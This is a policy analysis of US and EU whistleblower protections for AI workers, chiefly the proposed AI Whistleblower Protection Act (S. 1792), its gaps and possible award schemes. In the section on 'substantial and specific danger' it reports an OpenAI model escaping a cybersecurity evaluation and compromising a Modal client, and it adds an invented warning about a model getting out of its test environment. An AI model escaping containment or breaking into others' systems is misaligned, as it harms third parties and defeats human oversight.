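The European Union's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees. Once a whistleblower shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that the harm was not retaliation. The directive can also protect someone who goes public after official channels have failed to act, or because the public is in imminent danger. It doesn't protect reports of dangers that break no law. But the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger is more likely to be illegal in the EU than in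 the United States.

These rules apply to US companies that offer their models in the EU. An engineer in OpenAI's Dublin office can rely on the Irish law that implements the directive. A colleague in San Francisco can send the same information through the whistleblowing channel of the European Commission's AI Office, but a US court would probably not extend European employment protections to a dismissal in California.

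### Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Grassley introduced the bill, S. 1792, in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. One of the Democrats, Chris Coons, argued that technology companies know far more about the risks of their products than regulators, independent researchers and the public do (Office of Senator Coons (2025)).

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect reports about three things:

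- A violation of federal law related to the development, deployment or use of AI.
- A failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.
- A security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI.

The employee needs only a reasonable belief that the conduct falls into one of these groups.

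| | SB 53 (California) | Section 740 (New York) | S. 1792 (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53 | Illegal conduct and dangers to public health or safety | Breaches of federal law, dangers and weak security, if related to AI |
| People | Employees who handle critical safety risks at frontier developers | Employees and individual contractors, current and former | Employees and contractors, current and former |
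| Recipients | Managers, colleagues who can investigate, the attorney general, federal authorities | Supervisors and public bodies | Supervisors, colleagues who can act, regulators, law enforcement, Congress |
| NDAs | Bans contracts that prevent protected reports | No specific ban | Contracts cannot waive the employee's rights |
| Advance agreement to arbitrate | No ban | No ban | Not binding |
| Main remedies | Court orders and legal fees | Reinstatement, back pay, legal fees, sometimes punitive damages | Reinstatement, double back pay, compensation, legal fees |

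S. 1792 would also help employees who report ordinary securities fraud at private AI companies. It would probably protect an engineer who reports a false investor presentation only to a manager, because the false statement would be a federal violation related to the development of AI.

Devin Kim, the engineer suing xAI, would also have had a more direct claim, because he could have relied on the danger itself.

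The bill would not protect someone who goes to the press. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* argues that a law of this kind would have protected many concerns that employees have taken to the press in recent years, such as OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4o. But the law would have protected the employees only if they had raised these concerns with a supervisor, an agency or Congress instead. The rushed testing would also have had to break federal law or leave a serious danger without a proper response, because the bill does not treat breaking a company's own testing rules as a violation.

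### Where the federal proposals stood in December 2026

In July 2026, S. 1792 was still with the Senate committee that had received it 14 months earlier, according to PolicySoup's *S. 1792 (119th) Congressional Activities*. A companion bill, H.R. 3460, was before the House. Either bill will lapse if it has not passed by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

In June 2026, Grassley and Coons tried a faster route by introducing nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Congress almost always passes the bill, and it often includes unrelated measures. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), for example, includes a water resources act and a forestry act. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment added contractors to the people protected,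 but S. 1792 already covers them.

An amendment to this bill competes with many others. The Congressional Record for 24 June alone lists at least 90 that senators had submitted, all of which the Senate set aside for possible later consideration. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) announced a negotiated text on 8 December, based on the version the committee had approved on 16 June and the one the House had passed on 22 July. It is unclear from the announcement whether the negotiated text includes the AI whistleblower terms. If neither earlier version contained them, they would be in the text only if the negotiators had added them.

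The third proposal, *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), is a broad discussion draft that Obernolte, a Republican, wrote with the Democrat Lori Trahan. According to Sayidali and colleagues, its whistleblower terms cover internal and external reports, make NDAs unenforceable against a whistleblower and bar forced arbitration. They consider it weaker overall than S. 1792. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action on AI, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. The proposal was still a draft in August, and Congress had not enacted it by early December.

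The draft would also override some state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that these include the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, but not laws of general application. The draft could therefore override SB 53's whistleblower section, which applies only to AI developers, but section 740 of New York's Labor Law would probably remain in force. S. 1792 would not override state laws. Charlie Bullock of LawAI said on Lawfare's podcast episode about the bill, *A Right to Warn*, that he could not see it being a "huge giveaway to industry".

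### What is a "substantial and specific danger"?

The phrase comes from the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees. Courts applying it consider how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and how serious it would be. The danger does not have to be catastrophic, but a vague or remote fear is not enough.

The escape of an OpenAI model during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 shows what could pass. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that OpenAI had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards for the evaluation, and that the model also compromised a client of another technology firm, Modal. Suppose an engineer had written beforehand:

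> In three of ten practice runs, the model found a way out of the test environment. On Tuesday we will run it with the safeguards off on a machine that can reach the internet. It could break into other companies' systems.

This invented warning identifies the harm, how it could happen and the date, and the practice runs are evidence that the harm is likely. The warning would very probably meet the federal standard but might well fail California's, because the engineer would also need reason to expect more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

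Now suppose the engineer had written, "AI companies are moving too fast, and one day this technology could kill us all." This warning would probably not qualify, even though the feared harm is extreme and the engineer may be right, because it describes no particular system or failure and gives no reason to think that the harm is near. The engineer could fix this by naming the model that worries them and describing what they have seen it do.

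S. 1792 also creates a difficulty because it protects reports of a *failure to appropriately respond* to the danger, not reports of the danger alone. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis that shares the bill's name, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) call this wording unprecedented in federal whistleblower law. They argue that a company could claim almost any response was appropriate.

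Gitau and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they say that the employee must establish both the danger and the company's poor response, since a reasonable belief is enough. But the wording fits internal reports badly. An engineer who is first to notice a danger tells a manager before the company has had a chance to respond, so there may not yet be a poor response to report. Deleting the phrase about the company's response, as they recommend, would solve this.

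### Gaps in the bill

S. 1792 would stop a company from using a contract to take away a whistleblower's rights, but it would not punish the company for writing the contract. An engineer who believes the NDA is binding would still stay silent. Gitau and colleagues want to add a ban modelled on Rule 21F-17, covering any agreement that someone could reasonably understand as restricting a report. They also propose civil fines, which the bill lacks, of up to $10,000 for an individual and up to 1 percent of worldwide annual revenue for an organisation.

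The bill doubles back pay but does not mention equity. According to figures that Gitau and colleagues cite, an engineer at Anthropic earns a median of about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. If a dismissed engineer is out of work for two years, double back pay comes to about $2.2 million with equity and $1.1 million without it. Courts have not settled whether back pay includes equity, though a California court has held that stock options are not wages. Gitau and colleagues propose naming equity in the bill.

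The bill also leaves out some of the people best placed to find problems, because it defines an employer as someone who pays the whistleblower for work. Researchers at an independent testing organisation may examine a laboratory's model under an unpaid partnership, so the laboratory is not their employer and could cut off their access after an unwelcome finding. Gitau and colleagues would protect anyone whom a company gives access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

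Many engineers at AI laboratories hold visas that depend on their employer's sponsorship, so they can lose their right to live in the United States if they are dismissed. Gitau and colleagues propose that the law treat withdrawing sponsorship as retaliation and let the employee stay and work while a complaint is pending.

S. 1792 protects people only for something they have done, so an employee dismissed after being wrongly suspected of whistleblowing might have no claim. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, a set of proposals, would extend protection to anyone the employer perceives to be a whistleblower.

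Gitau and colleagues list the bill's six-year limit among its strengths, but that limit applies to lawsuits, and an employee must complain to the Labor Department before suing. The bill borrows the procedure for those complaints from an aviation safety law that allows only 90 days. An engineer who waited four months could lose the claim unless Congress applies the longer limit to both steps.

The bill also protects a whistleblower only for a "lawful act". Federal trade secret immunity covers confidential reports of suspected violations, but not reports of dangers that break no law. A company could argue that an engineer who gave a regulator confidential test results about such a danger had misused a trade secret and so lost the bill's protection. A court might well reject that argument because accepting it would defeat much of the bill's purpose, but Congress could rule it out by extending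 the immunity.

### The SEC Whistleblower Reform Act

Another Grassley bill, the SEC Whistleblower Reform Act, would change Section 21F. He introduced the current version with the Democrat Elizabeth Warren in March 2025, and it does not appear to have passed by December 2026. It would reverse the effect of *Digital Realty* by protecting employees who report a securities violation only to a supervisor. It would also make advance agreements to arbitrate retaliation claims unenforceable and generally require the SEC to make its first decision on an award claim within a year.

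Employees would still have to report to the SEC to earn an award. The bill would not help the water plant engineer, whose employer has not misled investors.

### Paying for a warning when there is no fine

S. 1792 offers no awards, and the defence bill amendment and the Great American AI Act appear to offer none. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* explains that Congress typically creates awards when it sets standards for a whole industry, which it has not yet done for AI. An award like the SEC's requires a rule, because the whistleblower receives a share of the penalty a company pays for breaking it.

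Congress could set large penalties and give whistleblowers a share of them. Under the Great American AI Act's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day, a developer that broke a reporting duty for 30 days could owe $30 million, and a whistleblower's share of 10 to 30 percent would be $3 million to $9 million. Under SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation, the same share would be at most $300,000 per violation. A narrower proposal, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act of 2025, would pay people who report illegal exports of advanced chips a share of the resulting fines.

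A danger that breaks no law leads to no fine, so the money for an award would have to come from taxpayers or a levy on the industry. The US government already pays for some information without collecting a fine. For example, the State Department's Rewards for Justice programme offers money for information about terrorists.

An AI programme could pay a fixed sum if an employee confidentially reported a dangerous capability to a government testing body, the body reproduced it, and the company or the government then took a significant step such as delaying the release. A levy of $2 million a year on each of the ten largest developers would fund four $5 million awards a year. These awards could arrive faster than the SEC's because nobody would have to win a case first. The engineer who needed a 31 percent chance of a $5 million award five years away would need only about a 25 percent chance if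 the money came within a year.

Such a programme might lead staff to wait for a flaw to become more serious before reporting it, or to exaggerate what a model can do. Software companies face similar problems when they pay outsiders to find security flaws, and they reduce them by paying only the first person to report a flaw that the company can reproduce. But a testing body cannot reproduce a manager's decision to ignore a warning, so under that rule some of the most important reports would earn nothing.

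Gitau and colleagues suggest a different incentive, letting a whistleblower's unvested equity vest early. The employer would bear the cost, so the government would not need a fund. But they propose it as a remedy for retaliation, so it would not reward a whistleblower whose employer listened and treated them well.

### Objections

Companies may fear that these laws will spread trade secrets. S. 1792 limits this risk by protecting reports only if they go to government agencies, Congress or people inside the company. Congress is the least secure of these. Grassley's office, for example, shared the OpenAI whistleblowers' letter with reporters. That letter was about contract terms, but a leaked technical report could do more damage, so it would be sensible to also require congressional offices to keep trade secrets confidential.

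The security objection is more serious for public disclosures than for reports to the government. Gitau and colleagues want to protect employees who go public if official channels have failed, if the danger is imminent and serious, or if the employee reasonably believes that reporting would be futile or lead to retaliation. They exclude classified information, but unclassified information can also be dangerous, such as a method for breaking into banks. Excluding model weights and working attack instructions as well would let employees warn the public without giving criminals the means to cause the harm. For reports to the government, the bill could well improve security, since it protects an engineer who reveals that a company's weights are easy to steal.

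Critics can fairly call "appropriately respond" vague, but "substantial and specific danger" is less vague because courts have interpreted it for decades. S. 1792 also defines AI very broadly. It might cover a trucking company that used AI to plan its routes and broke federal limits on drivers' hours. That would make the law much wider than its title suggests, though it is hard to see why the company should be allowed to punish a driver for reporting the violation.

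Small firms would have few new duties. S. 1792 has no minimum company size, but it requires no hotline, audit or regular report, and SB 53 requires only the largest developers to provide an anonymous channel. A start-up could still face an expensive lawsuit from an employee dismissed for poor work. This risk would grow if Congress adopted another of Gitau and colleagues' proposals, a presumption that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation. The employer could rebut the presumption, but a small firm with poor performance records would find this harder than a large one. The proposed fines would at least scale with revenue. A fine of 1 percent would be $50 million for a company with annual revenue of $5 billion and $20,000 for one with $2 million.
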